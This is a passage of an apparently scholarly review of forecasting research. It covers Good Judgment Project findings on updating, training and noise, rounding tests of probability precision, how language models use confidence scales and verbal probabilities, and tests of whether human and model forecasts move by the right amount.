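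Frequent updating was the strongest single predictor of accuracy in the first two years. But people made an average of only 1.58 forecasts per question, so many frequent updaters may have returned to a question only once or twice. The study did not measure how finely people divided the probability scale, which other researchers tested by rounding the forecasts.

The best forecasters also differed from the rest more in discrimination than in calibration. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that a person's discrimination on half the questions correlated at 0.57 with overall accuracy on the other half, compared with 0.36 for calibration. Most people were fairly well calibrated. Moore and colleagues found that confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 3 percentage points across almost 500,000 forecasts over three years.

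### What training and teamwork changed

These correlations cannot show that a trait or habit makes people accurate. The evidence for training and teamwork is stronger because the researchers randomly assigned people to them. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) concluded that both improved accuracy.

The training took less than an hour. It taught people to begin with a comparison class, which means asking how often similar events have happened. It also advised them to average several estimates, use statistical models where they exist, and watch for errors such as overconfidence. Chang and colleagues compared trained and untrained people in all four years.

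| Year | Brier score, untrained | Brier score, trained | Improvement | Forecasts per question, untrained | Forecasts per question, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% | 1.35 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% | 1.47 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% | 1.90 | 4.27 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% | 2.53 | 3.11 |

The training was brief but produced useful gains. Moore and colleagues report that it also halved overconfidence over the following year. In the first year, the project tested a different course, on imagining scenarios and questioning assumptions, which improved scores by 11%. Because the two courses taught quite different things but had almost the same effect, it is hard to tell which advice mattered.

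Teamwork improved accuracy more than training did. Teams of about 15 people, who never had to meet, used a website to share news articles, explain their forecasts and criticize one another's reasoning. Members could benefit from both the criticism and the information others had found.

A later reanalysis, *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, challenges the 2014 conclusions, focusing on differences in method that the original analysis did not control for. One possible problem is timing, because people chose when to forecast, and forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches. Comparing people on the same question doesn't remove the advantage of forecasting later. If training led people to forecast later or update more often, some of the gain in accuracy may have come from newer information rather than better reasoning.

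In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which of ten principles they had used for each forecast. Forecasts that cited comparison classes had an average error of 0.17 on a standardized scale, compared with 0.37 for those that cited no principle. Errors were higher for forecasts that cited the advice to "adjust and update" (0.44) or other people's perspectives (0.63). People may have turned to other perspectives when they felt unsure, so these results are not good evidence against either piece of advice. But they also don't support the idea that those two principles produced the gains from training.

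### Bias, information and noise

Training could improve people's forecasts by correcting a consistent error, helping them learn more from the news, or making their judgments less erratic. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model that separates these effects. *Bias* is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. *Information* is the part of a forecaster's judgment that varies with what eventually happens. *Noise* is variation unrelated to what happens, such as giving a different probability after reading the same article on another day.

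Suppose the evidence supports a 70% forecast. A biased forecaster always says 80%, while a noisy one says 60% half the time and 80% the other half. Both have an expected squared error of 0.22, compared with 0.21 for always forecasting 70%, so we cannot tell them apart by their scores alone. Over many such questions, however, the biased forecasts are too high on average and the noisy ones are not. Information and noise both make forecasts vary from question to question, but only information makes them higher for events that happen than for events that do not.

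The model analyzes two groups together, such as trained and untrained forecasters, and estimates how they differ in bias, information and noise. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a blog summary of the results, reports that most known ways to improve accuracy work mainly by reducing noise. Training reduced noise slightly, and teamwork reduced it a lot. Teamwork also added information when the outcome was near and reduced bias when it was further away. Superforecasters showed a broadly similar pattern to people in teams.

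This finding is surprising because much of the training was about avoiding biases. It also suggests another explanation for why people who revised in small steps were more accurate. A noisy forecaster's probabilities jump around even when there is little news, so small revisions may be a sign of low noise rather than a cause of it. Slides about the model from the business school INSEAD (2023) recommend reducing noise through more disciplined judgment, as in training, or by combining several people's forecasts. Averaging independent forecasts cancels much of their noise but leaves any bias they share.

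### Which measures predict accuracy best?

An organizer who wants to find good forecasters can use questionnaires, observe how people behave, or wait for results. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) compared these approaches in a later IARPA tournament. The first season, in 2018, had 188 questions, and the study followed 326 volunteers who made at least five forecasts. As questions closed, the researchers repeatedly estimated each person's skill and used the estimates to predict accuracy on questions that were still open.

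Questionnaires were useful at the start, but after only 20 questions had closed, past performance (accuracy and number of forecasts) was a better predictor of later accuracy. Until about 40 questions had closed, the number of forecasts was a better guide than accuracy, which is a noisy measure after so few questions. After 80 questions, a model with all the information accounted for 57% of the differences in forecasters' accuracy on later questions. In a separate analysis of the same season, traits and demographic details alone accounted for 14%.

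Atanasov and Himmelstein ran a similar comparison on the Good Judgment Project's data, using a regression method that drops predictors that contribute too little to justify the added complexity. When no results were available yet, the best predictor of accuracy was how close a person's first forecasts were to the crowd's combined forecast. The next best was how far those first forecasts were from an even split between the possible answers. Frequent updates, small updates and intelligence contributed less. The method dropped open-mindedness, political knowledge, education and self-rated expertise.

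Closeness to the crowd's forecast is a useful sign of accuracy because the combined forecast is usually more accurate than those of most members. This measure would fail to identify a forecaster who is right when everyone else is wrong, so it cannot replace scoring against actual results. In the same data, a person's accuracy on half of their questions had a correlation of 0.74 with their accuracy on the other half. The correlation from one year to the next was about 0.45, so forecasters do differ in skill, but their skill can change over time.

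### Signs of skill or causes of it?

The volunteers scored unusually high on some traits, which may have hidden how much those traits matter. Mellers and colleagues' forecasters did about as well on a test of cognitive reflection as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and they averaged 5.9 out of 7 on the open-mindedness questionnaire. When almost everyone scores high on a trait, it can explain little of the differences in their accuracy, even if it matters a great deal in the wider population.

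The second season of the later tournament offers a partial check, because Himmelstein and colleagues studied 547 paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk instead of volunteers. Intelligence and past accuracy still predicted future accuracy. Open-mindedness did not, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't matter, because people's answers to its questionnaire items were barely correlated.

Differences in effort are a more serious problem for the finding about updating. People who care about doing well may read more, think longer and return to their forecasts more often. The paid workers had to make at least five forecasts per session, which made their effort more equal. Among them, past accuracy was from the start a better predictor than the number of forecasts, as we would expect if the volunteers' forecast counts had partly measured motivation.

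Frequent updaters gained their advantage after the first forecast, when they could use new information. The effect of updating disappeared when Mellers and colleagues scored only first forecasts and grew when they scored only last forecasts. The other predictors in their model remained strong for first forecasts. General diligence therefore cannot fully explain the advantage, because it should have improved frequent updaters' first forecasts too.

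Suppose two people give an event a 60% chance, and halfway through the forecasting period, news makes it much more likely. One raises the forecast to 90% and the other leaves it at 60%. If the event happens, the first person's average Brier score is 0.17 and the second's is 0.32, although their initial forecasts were equally good. But the gain depends on having learned the news. Someone who changed the forecast at random just as often would usually do worse. For the same reason, training a language model to revise its forecasts often would not necessarily make it more accurate.

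The training experiments do not show how much updating itself improves accuracy. Chang and colleagues estimate that extra forecasts per question explain part of the benefit of training in the first and third years. Yet in the third year, trained people made more than twice as many forecasts per question as untrained people, and training improved accuracy the least of the four years. The questions and participants changed between years, so this comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would randomly assign some people to revisit their forecasts every week and others to leave them unchanged.

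Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend that organizers looking for open-minded people pay more attention to how often forecasters update than to their questionnaire answers. This is sensible advice for finding accurate forecasters, but frequent updating doesn't show that someone is open-minded, because a person can revise a forecast every day while reading only articles that support it. Among the 743 people in Mellers and colleagues' study, the correlation between updating and open-mindedness was only 0.05.

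## Do models use the whole probability scale?

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a finding by Mellers and colleagues that typical forecasters favored multiples of 10%, while superforecasters were the most likely to give more precise numbers such as 63%. Researchers can test whether the extra precision carries information by rounding the forecasts to the nearest 10% and checking whether they get worse.

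### The rounding test

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, ran this test on the Good Judgment Project's data. Their opening example is from 1961, when the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were good. Intelligence analysts still mostly express probabilities in words, and their official vocabularies divide the scale into seven ranges. Many analysts argue that world politics is too complex for finer distinctions.

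Friedman and colleagues analyzed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes/no questions. They divided the probability scale into equal bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and recomputed the Brier score. Seven bins represent the official vocabularies, three represent "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, and two represent phrases such as "we judge", which convey only that something is more likely than not. The table shows how much the Brier score rose on the average question, with the median question in parentheses.

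| Group | Brier score before rounding | 7 bins | 3 bins | 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained teams | 0.136 | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |

Every group lost accuracy, and the best forecasters lost the most. But the averages for superforecasters make the loss look larger than it is. If a superforecaster gives an event a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, rounding the forecast to 7.1%, the midpoint of the lowest seventh of the scale, multiplies the squared error by 51 but increases it by only 0.005. The medians are less sensitive to such cases.

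Rounding superforecasters' forecasts to seven bins reduced accuracy in every part of the scale, from a median of 1.0% for forecasts near 50% to 32.2% for those nearest 0% or 100%. Among all forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts improved the median score by 0.5%, probably because it made overconfident people's forecasts less extreme.

The time horizon made little difference. Friedman and colleagues excluded near-certain forecasts from a question's last two weeks, split the rest into three equal groups by time remaining, and found broadly the same results in each. The average forecast was made 76 days before its question closed, so the data cannot show whether fine distinctions help in forecasting events years away.

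To compare types of question, they found the smallest number of bins for each question at which rounding no longer caused a detectable loss. This threshold averaged 6.1 bins over 375 questions and exceeded seven for 42% of them. A question's region and topic did little to predict its threshold. But each question has only one outcome, so its threshold partly reflects how extreme the forecasts were.

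The same threshold, computed for each person, averaged 11.3 bins for superforecasters. A regression implies about four bins for a typical person outside that group. Training and teamwork each added roughly half a bin, while education, numeracy and thinking style made no significant difference. People who answered more questions had higher thresholds, partly because a larger sample makes small losses easier to detect.

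### Why rounding measures information

When an event has probability p, reporting r instead adds (p − r)² to the expected Brier score. If c is the midpoint to which researchers round the forecast, rounding changes the expected score by

(p − c)² − (p − r)².

Suppose a forecaster says 63% and the researchers round it to 60%. If the true probability is 63%, rounding adds 0.0009 to the expected score. If it is 60% and the forecaster added the extra 3 points at random, rounding subtracts 0.0009. Using numbers that aren't multiples of ten therefore does not by itself help a forecaster pass the test. In Friedman and colleagues' regression, people who used more such numbers did not have significantly higher thresholds.

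Resolution, the part of the Brier score that rewards sorting events by likelihood, is a poor substitute for this test. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) notes that more bins improve resolution. But measured resolution can rise even when the extra digits are random. If every forecast were a different number, each bin would contain one event, its frequency would be 0 or 1, and resolution would be perfect.

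For a forecaster whose probabilities are all correct and spread evenly over the scale, rounding to bins of width w produces an error that is equally likely to be anywhere between −w/2 and w/2. The average loss from rounding is the average square of this error, w²/12.

| Rounding | Average cost in Brier score |
|---|---|
| To the nearest 5% | 0.0002 |
| To the nearest 10% | 0.0008 |
| Into 7 bins | 0.0017 |
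| Into 3 bins | 0.0093 |
| Into 2 bins | 0.0208 |

The last three calculated losses are about 1%, 6% and 14% of the overall Brier score of 0.153. The actual median losses were 1.2%, 7.3% and 22.1%. Actual losses were larger in coarse bins because many forecasts lie at the ends of the scale. About 19% were exactly 0% or 100%, and moving a correct 0% forecast to 25% adds 0.0625 to its Brier score.

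Rounding forecasts to tenths adds very little to the expected Brier penalty but can increase the expected logarithmic penalty without limit. If an event has a 98% chance, rounding the forecast to 100% adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier penalty. The expected logarithmic penalty rises from 0.098 for a forecast of 98% to 0.139 for 99.9%, 0.184 for 99.99%, and infinity for 100%, because the event fails to happen 2% of the time. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model with several scoring rules and limited its forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which caps the logarithmic penalty at about 6.9.

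### What rounding can miss

A forecaster can have fine-grained information and still show no loss from rounding. Suppose two events have true probabilities of 63.5% and 66.5%, and someone forecasts 62% and 68%. The forecaster has correctly identified the more likely event but exaggerated the difference, and each forecast is off by 1.5 points. Rounding both forecasts to 65% still leaves each off by 1.5 points, so the expected score doesn't change, even though the forecasts no longer show which event is more likely.

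Shuffling forecasts within each bin avoids this problem. In the example, swapping the two forecasts would put each off by 4.5 points and raise the average squared error from 0.0002 to 0.0020. If the fine digits were random, shuffling would not change the error on average. Shuffling also keeps the same set of numbers in each bin, so unlike rounding, it does not make an overconfident forecaster more cautious.

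Equal bins also hide differences between very small risks. Chances of 1% and 0.1% fall in the same bin, and confusing them adds less than 0.0001 to the Brier score, but an insurer would care a great deal about the difference.

### How models use a 0–100 scale

Language models use few of the numbers on a confidence scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The questions came from three datasets covering general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 distinct numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings.

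| Model | Most common rating | Share of ratings | Distinct values used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 21 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 28 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 19 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 24 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 17 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 15 | 0.74 |

Easy questions don't fully explain these favorite values, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was right only 79% of the time when it gave 100. Still, the AUROC column shows that a model using just a few values can distinguish right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Similarly, people's forecasts kept most of their accuracy when grouped into three bins.

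Clustering also makes expected calibration error (ECE) less reliable. On general-knowledge questions, the same GPT-5.2 ratings gave an ECE of 0.082 with bins of equal width and 0.051 with bins holding equal numbers of answers.

To look for the source of the clustering, Dai and Wang examined the probabilities that two open models assigned to number tokens. Among the five most likely tokens, multiples of five accounted for 92% of the probability in Llama 4 Maverick and 94% in Qwen3-235B. These shares closely matched how often the models wrote multiples of five. Dai and Wang suggest that the preference comes from how common round numbers are in pretraining text. That is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it, because a model writes the tokens to which it assigns the highest probability, so the two measures would agree whatever caused the preference.

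Models still favored multiples of five on unusual scales. On a scale from 3 to 38, these made up 58% to 68% of each model's ratings but only about a fifth of the available whole numbers. Models also often gave numbers outside the range, in up to 21% of answers. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence at all, their ratings still clustered near the top.

### Does a coarser scale help?

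Dai and Wang also compared confidence scales ranging from 0–5 to 0–100. They measured self-monitoring with *meta-d′*, which comes from research on how people detect faint signals. In that field, d′ measures how well someone tells two kinds of cases apart, such as a tone and silence. Meta-d′ measures, in the same units, how well the person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives an efficiency ratio, which is 1 when the confidence reflects all the information behind the answers and 0 when it reflects none.

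The 0–20 scale gave the highest ratio in all six models and in a seventh, Llama 3 8B. GPT-5.2's ratio rose from 0.92 on the 0–100 scale to 0.95, Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89, and Qwen3-30B's from 0.62 to 0.68. The 0–5 scale did worst in every model. Answer accuracy stayed about the same. The 0–20 scale kept its advantage when the researchers varied the wording and the randomness of the output.

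Two features of the method weaken this result. Dai and Wang also compute d′ from stated confidence, so their ratio does not compare confidence with an independent measure of performance. They also count confidence as high only above 90% or 95% of the range. GPT-5.2's most common rating on the 0–100 scale, 95, exceeds only the lower cutoff, while on a 0–10 scale only a 10 exceeds either. Some differences between scales may therefore depend on where round numbers fall relative to the cutoffs. However, ECE was also lowest on the 0–20 scale, falling from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2.

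A smaller scale does not always help. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave four models problems with a single correct probability that they could work out from a base rate and new evidence. Scales of 0–13 and 0–15 raised the average error by 7 to 12 percentage points compared with 0–100. This may be because percentages are awkward to convert to thirteenths and fifteenths, whereas each step on a 0–20 scale is exactly 5%. That explanation fits Dai and Wang's finding that a 0–73 scale reduced the efficiency ratio in all six models.

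Some forecasting prompts include instructions to be precise. The prompt in *AlphaBet* (2026) includes an instruction to distinguish 0.6 from 0.7 and the line "This precision is where forecasting skill lives." One of the prompts in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes an instruction not to favor round numbers unnecessarily. A model that can tell a 60% event from a 70% event is more accurate, because confusing them worsens its Brier score by 0.01 on average. But an instruction can change the digits a model writes without changing what it knows. Dai and Wang found that models monitored themselves no better on a 0–100 scale than on a 0–20 scale, even though the 0–100 scale has five times as many levels.

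### Words of probability

Models often express probabilities in words, which divide the scale still more coarsely. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what number from 0 to 100 each of eleven expressions stood for, and compared the answers with a summary of 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the others higher numbers. The biggest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for models and 37 for people, though people also disagree widely among themselves about that word.

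A patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may therefore infer a lower probability than the model assigns to the word. Petridis and colleagues found weak evidence that this gap is larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones.

They also tested how accurately models convert a probability into words and back. A model received a number, chose a word for it, and in a separate request turned that word back into a number. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average error of 4.5 percentage points. An error of that size adds 0.002 to the expected Brier score, about as much as rounding an ideal forecaster's probabilities into seven bins. Four small models had average errors of 26 to 28 points, worse than the 25 points expected from always answering 50%.

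A limited vocabulary explains only part of these errors. GPT-5.5's words translated back into 15 distinct numbers, and a perfectly consistent model with 15 values could achieve an average error of 1.7 points. The rest of the error came from inconsistency between the two translations. A human reader would add error by interpreting the words differently.

### Asking for several estimates

Another way to get a finer number is to ask for several estimates in one answer and average them. Jhang gave GPT-6.1 Sol a description of a keen hiker and birdwatcher, and asked how likely it was that the man drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. The model said 2% when asked for one number. When asked for five estimates with weights, it gave numbers from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. The three decimal places come from the averaging and do not show that the model knew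 more.

In a later experiment, Jhang compared four prompts on the problems about updating a base rate and on problems that described the same groups by either their success or failure rates. The table shows the average error across four models, in percentage points.

| Prompt | Updating problems | Success/failure problems |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Arithmetic steps, then one number | 0.76 | 0.00 |
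| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Asking models for several estimates reduced errors on one type of problem and increased them on the other, while having them work through the arithmetic nearly eliminated errors on both. Asking for weights increased errors on both types. Replacing the weighted average with an equal average of the same estimates changed the errors by less than 0.1 points, so the weighted averaging did not cause the increase. Asking for weights must have changed the estimates the models produced.

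The effect also varied by model. In another of Jhang's tests, the prompt stated that an outcome had occurred and then asked for its probability. When asked for five weighted estimates instead of one number, gpt-oss-120b gave answers about 10 points further from 100%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave answers about 4 points closer.

### Getting finer values from round answers

Averaging answers from separate attempts can reveal information that no single answer contains. If a model writes 60% in seven attempts out of ten and 70% in the other three, the average is 63%. This average is useful if the mix of answers shifts with the evidence. If the model writes 95% every time, averaging adds nothing.

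A better score after averaging does not prove that the finer value is informative. For any question, whatever the outcome,

average of the separate Brier scores − Brier score of the average forecast = variance of the forecasts.

Five forecasts of 50%, 60%, 60%, 60% and 70% have a variance of 0.004, so averaging them would improve the score by 0.004. That is about five times what an ideal forecaster would lose by rounding its probabilities to tenths. The improvement would remain even if researchers rounded the average to the nearest 10%, since the average is already exactly 60%. A fair test of whether the extra digits help would compare the averaged forecasts before and after rounding.

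Token probabilities can provide a finer value from a single answer. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) describes a method that averages over the digits a model might have written. Suppose the model writes 95 after giving the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8. The average first digit is 8.7, which contributes 87 points. If the second digit had an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0, its average is 4, which brings the total to 91.

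This matters when someone wants to accept only the most reliable answers. If many answers have a confidence of exactly 95%, they must accept or reject all of them. In one comparison, users would have had to reject 39.7% of answers to reach 98% accuracy with the model's written numbers, but only 28.1% with the finer numbers from its token probabilities. The token probabilities therefore distinguished between answers with the same written confidence.

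*Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (Soru and Marshall, 2025) applied a similar idea to forecasting. It averaged the probabilities GPT-4o could give for an event, weighting each by how likely the model was to write it. The system had a Brier score of 0.186 on 72 events, compared with 0.236 for GPT-4o alone. But it also searched the news and recalibrated its forecasts, so the gain may have little to do with the averaging. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses the probabilities of all the number tokens on a 0–100 or 0–9 scale in training, and CREDO also trains its confidence through token probabilities.

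### A rounding test for AI forecasts

No published study appears to have applied Friedman and colleagues' test to AI forecasts. Dai and Wang's work is similar, but it concerns confidence in answers to questions with known answers. Changing the scale in the prompt can also change how a model responds, whereas rounding afterward leaves the original forecasts unchanged.

ForecastBench, a public benchmark of questions about future events, would suit this test because its organizers publish the questions, forecasts and outcomes. Researchers could round each model's forecasts into two, three, seven, ten and twenty bins and compare the Brier scores on the same questions. They should first correct each model's overconfidence using a separate set of questions, because rounding might otherwise improve extreme forecasts and hide a loss of information. As a second check, they could shuffle forecasts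 within bins. The benchmark also includes human forecasts, so the same analysis could show whether models or people make finer distinctions.

The main difficulty in measuring the loss from rounding is sample size. For the ideal forecaster, rounding to tenths typically raises or lowers the score on a single question by about 0.024, nearly 30 times the average loss of 0.0008. Researchers would need about 3,200 independent questions for the average loss to reach twice its standard error. If forecasts were rounded to three bins instead, about 300 would be enough. Questions about the same election or economic series are not independent, so researchers would have to group them when estimating the standard error.

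A model that already writes mostly round numbers would lose little from rounding to tenths, even if its token probabilities contained finer information. Researchers would therefore need to test the forecast the model wrote, the average over repeated attempts, and the forecast computed from token probabilities. The last two would require new runs on questions whose outcomes the models could not already know.

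## Do models revise their forecasts by the right amount?

Rounding tests treat a forecast as a single number, but questions in a forecasting tournament stay open for weeks or months, and forecasters can revise their answers as news comes in. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analyzed more than 400,000 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project and found that the most accurate people revised often and in small steps. Whether a language model should do the same depends on why frequent, small revisions go with accuracy and on how much the evidence justifies changing the forecast.

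### What accurate people did

The study covered 515 people who worked alone and had revised a forecast on at least ten questions. It measured three habits. *Frequency* is the number of forecasts a person made per question, counting the first but not repeats of the previous number. *Magnitude* is the average size of a change. *Confirmation propensity* is the share of a person's forecasts that repeated the previous number. Someone who enters 25%, 25% again, 45% and then 9% on a question has a frequency of 3, a magnitude of 28 points and a confirmation propensity of 25%.

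Each person's habits were measured on half of their questions and their accuracy on the other half, as in Atanasov and Himmelstein's analysis. The regression predicts a Brier score of 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 2, for an untrained person with average habits. The table shows the prediction when one habit is a standard deviation below or above average.

| Habit | Low value | Brier score | High value | Brier score |
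|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average step | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of confirmations | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

People who revise often and people who revise in small steps seem to be more accurate for different reasons. As in Mellers and colleagues' data, people who revised often gained their advantage after the first forecast, and they also clicked on more news links. People who revised in small steps did not read more news, and their advantage came mainly from better first forecasts, which needed less correction.

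A simulation supports this reading. Shrinking everyone's revisions by 30% made the final forecasts up to 4% worse, while enlarging the revisions by 20% to 30% made the forecasts 0.3% better. Telling people to make smaller revisions would therefore probably have made their forecasts worse, even though the people who made small revisions were the better forecasters.

The project's randomized training also led people to revise in steps that were 12% smaller on average, though the course did not advise them to prefer small steps. Trained people revised 15% more often, but that difference could be due to chance. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller steps account for 29% of the effect of training on accuracy. This estimate is less certain than the effect itself, because the researchers randomized the training and not the steps. For example, the advice to begin with a comparison class could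 have improved people's first forecasts, which would have made them more accurate and left them with less to revise. The 29% would then include accuracy gains that the smaller steps did not cause.

### How far should a forecast move?

Someone who expects to say 40% next week, on average, should say 40% today. If p₀ is a forecaster's present belief and p₁ is the next one, then a forecaster who uses all the available evidence satisfies

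expected value of p₁ = p₀.

This is the *martingale property*. Under it, forecasters can still know that a big change is coming, as on election night, and a small rise can be more likely than a fall. A forecast of 95% will usually drift upward, but the rare falls must be large enough to balance the rises.

The property also determines how much a forecast should move in total, which is the basis of a test by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin. They measure the uncertainty in a belief as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Because p₁ averages out to p₀,

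expected (p₁ − p₀)²
= expected p₁² − p₀²
= p₀(1 − p₀) − expected p₁(1 − p₁).

The expected squared change therefore equals the uncertainty that the step is expected to remove. When we add up all the steps until the outcome is known, the terms in the middle cancel:

expected sum of squared changes = p₀(1 − p₀).

If a well-calibrated forecast starts at 30%, the squares of its changes should add up to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average by the time the answer is known. If the answer arrives all at once, the forecast rises 70 points with probability 0.3 or falls 30 points with probability 0.7, so the expected squared change is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If each piece of news moves the forecast by ten points, each step adds 0.1² = 0.01, so the forecast takes 21 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%. With five-point steps, it takes 84. Small steps are right only when evidence arrives in small pieces,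 as it might during a long negotiation. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to clinical trials, where a few announcements carry most of the information.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) points out that the identity holds no matter what process generates the news. Researchers can therefore test forecasters without knowing what the forecasters read. They calculate movement minus the reduction in uncertainty for each question, then average the results over many questions. A positive average is called *excess movement*.

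The test can miss a complete failure to update. Someone who says 30% and never looks at the question again will pass, as long as such events happen 30% of the time, because the only movement is the jump to 0% or 100% when the question resolves. Excess movement can also come from an inaccurate initial forecast. If an event has a 30% chance and a forecaster says 10% until it resolves, the expected movement is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25, compared with a starting uncertainty of 0.09.

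People who revised in small steps came close to passing, with average excess movement of 0.006, compared with 0.074 for people who revised in large steps. On average, people moved too much, yet in the simulation most of them would have done better with larger revisions. Both can be true if people respond too little to real news and their revisions also vary randomly, which adds movement without adding information. That would fit the evidence from Satopää and colleagues' model that noise explains much of the difference between good and bad forecasters.

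### Small models and single headlines

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) introduces EvolveCast, a test built from 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item. The questions came from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. When a user commented on a question, the researchers searched for articles from the preceding week and kept the one most similar to the comment. Each model forecast once from the question alone, as of the date it was posted, and again with the article's headline and date added. The researchers compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the site's combined human forecast over the same period.

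The test compares models with the crowd rather than with the outcome, because a low forecast can be reasonable even if the event then happens. The drawback is that a model is marked wrong whenever it disagrees with the crowd, even when the crowd is slow or mistaken.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often revise their forecasts in the right direction but by too little, though their figures only weakly support the claim about direction. They classed each change as up, down or unchanged, so random guessing would agree with the crowd a third of the time. The six models, all open and with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, agreed with the crowd in 22% to 35% of cases. When the researchers asked the two larger reasoning models outright whether the news should raise, lower or not change the forecast, agreement rose from 35% to 47% for one and from 34% to 49% for the other.

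The evidence on the size of the revisions is also indirect. A model's change typically differed from the crowd's by 15 to 17 points, but that does not show which changed more. Reading the news left the models' forecasts further from the crowd's than before, which could happen if the crowd's forecasts changed and the models' did not, or if the models' changed in the wrong direction.

Several features of the design make it hard to say how far the models should have moved:

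- The crowd had seen everything published since the question opened, while the model saw one headline, so a smaller change may have been the right response to it. Supplying all the headlines in order did not help, however, and agreement for the two larger reasoning models fell to 32% and 30%.
- Models stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, which rules out a change of two or three points.
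- The researchers rescaled the crowd's probabilities with a formula that turns 50% into 0.5 and 100% into 0.73. A crowd that moved from even odds to certainty would count as moving only 23 points.
- The models never saw their own first forecasts, so the test compares two fresh forecasts and not a forecast with its revision.

Larger models with search tools forecast better as news comes in. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 230 past events at several dates per event, and let them search only articles published by each date. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. Without search, it stayed flat. Scores improved most at dates when the models recorded more new evidence. The revisions therefore helped on average, but this does not show that they were the right size.

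### Drift without new evidence

A model can also change its forecast while it reasons, before it has learned anything new. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured whether these changes are predictable. They had GPT-4o read each step of a model's reasoning and estimate the probability that the text expressed. They then fitted the regression

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + error.

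The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero if the martingale property holds. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. If M = 0.1, the expected one-step change is 6 points higher for a belief of 80% than for a belief of 20%. A negative score means that beliefs tend to move back toward the middle.

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of problem. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and problem had a positive score.

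| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| Forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.037 |
| Deciding whether to accept a conference paper | 0.086 |
| Contested opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView | 0.103 |

In forecasting, Martingale Scores further from zero were associated with worse accuracy. When the Martingale Score was near zero, the Brier score was slightly better than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%. When it was about 0.04, the Brier score was worse than 0.25. There was no such link for conference papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are erratic. The forecasting result compares whole setups, so it does not prove that drift caused the errors, since a weak model might both drift more and know less.

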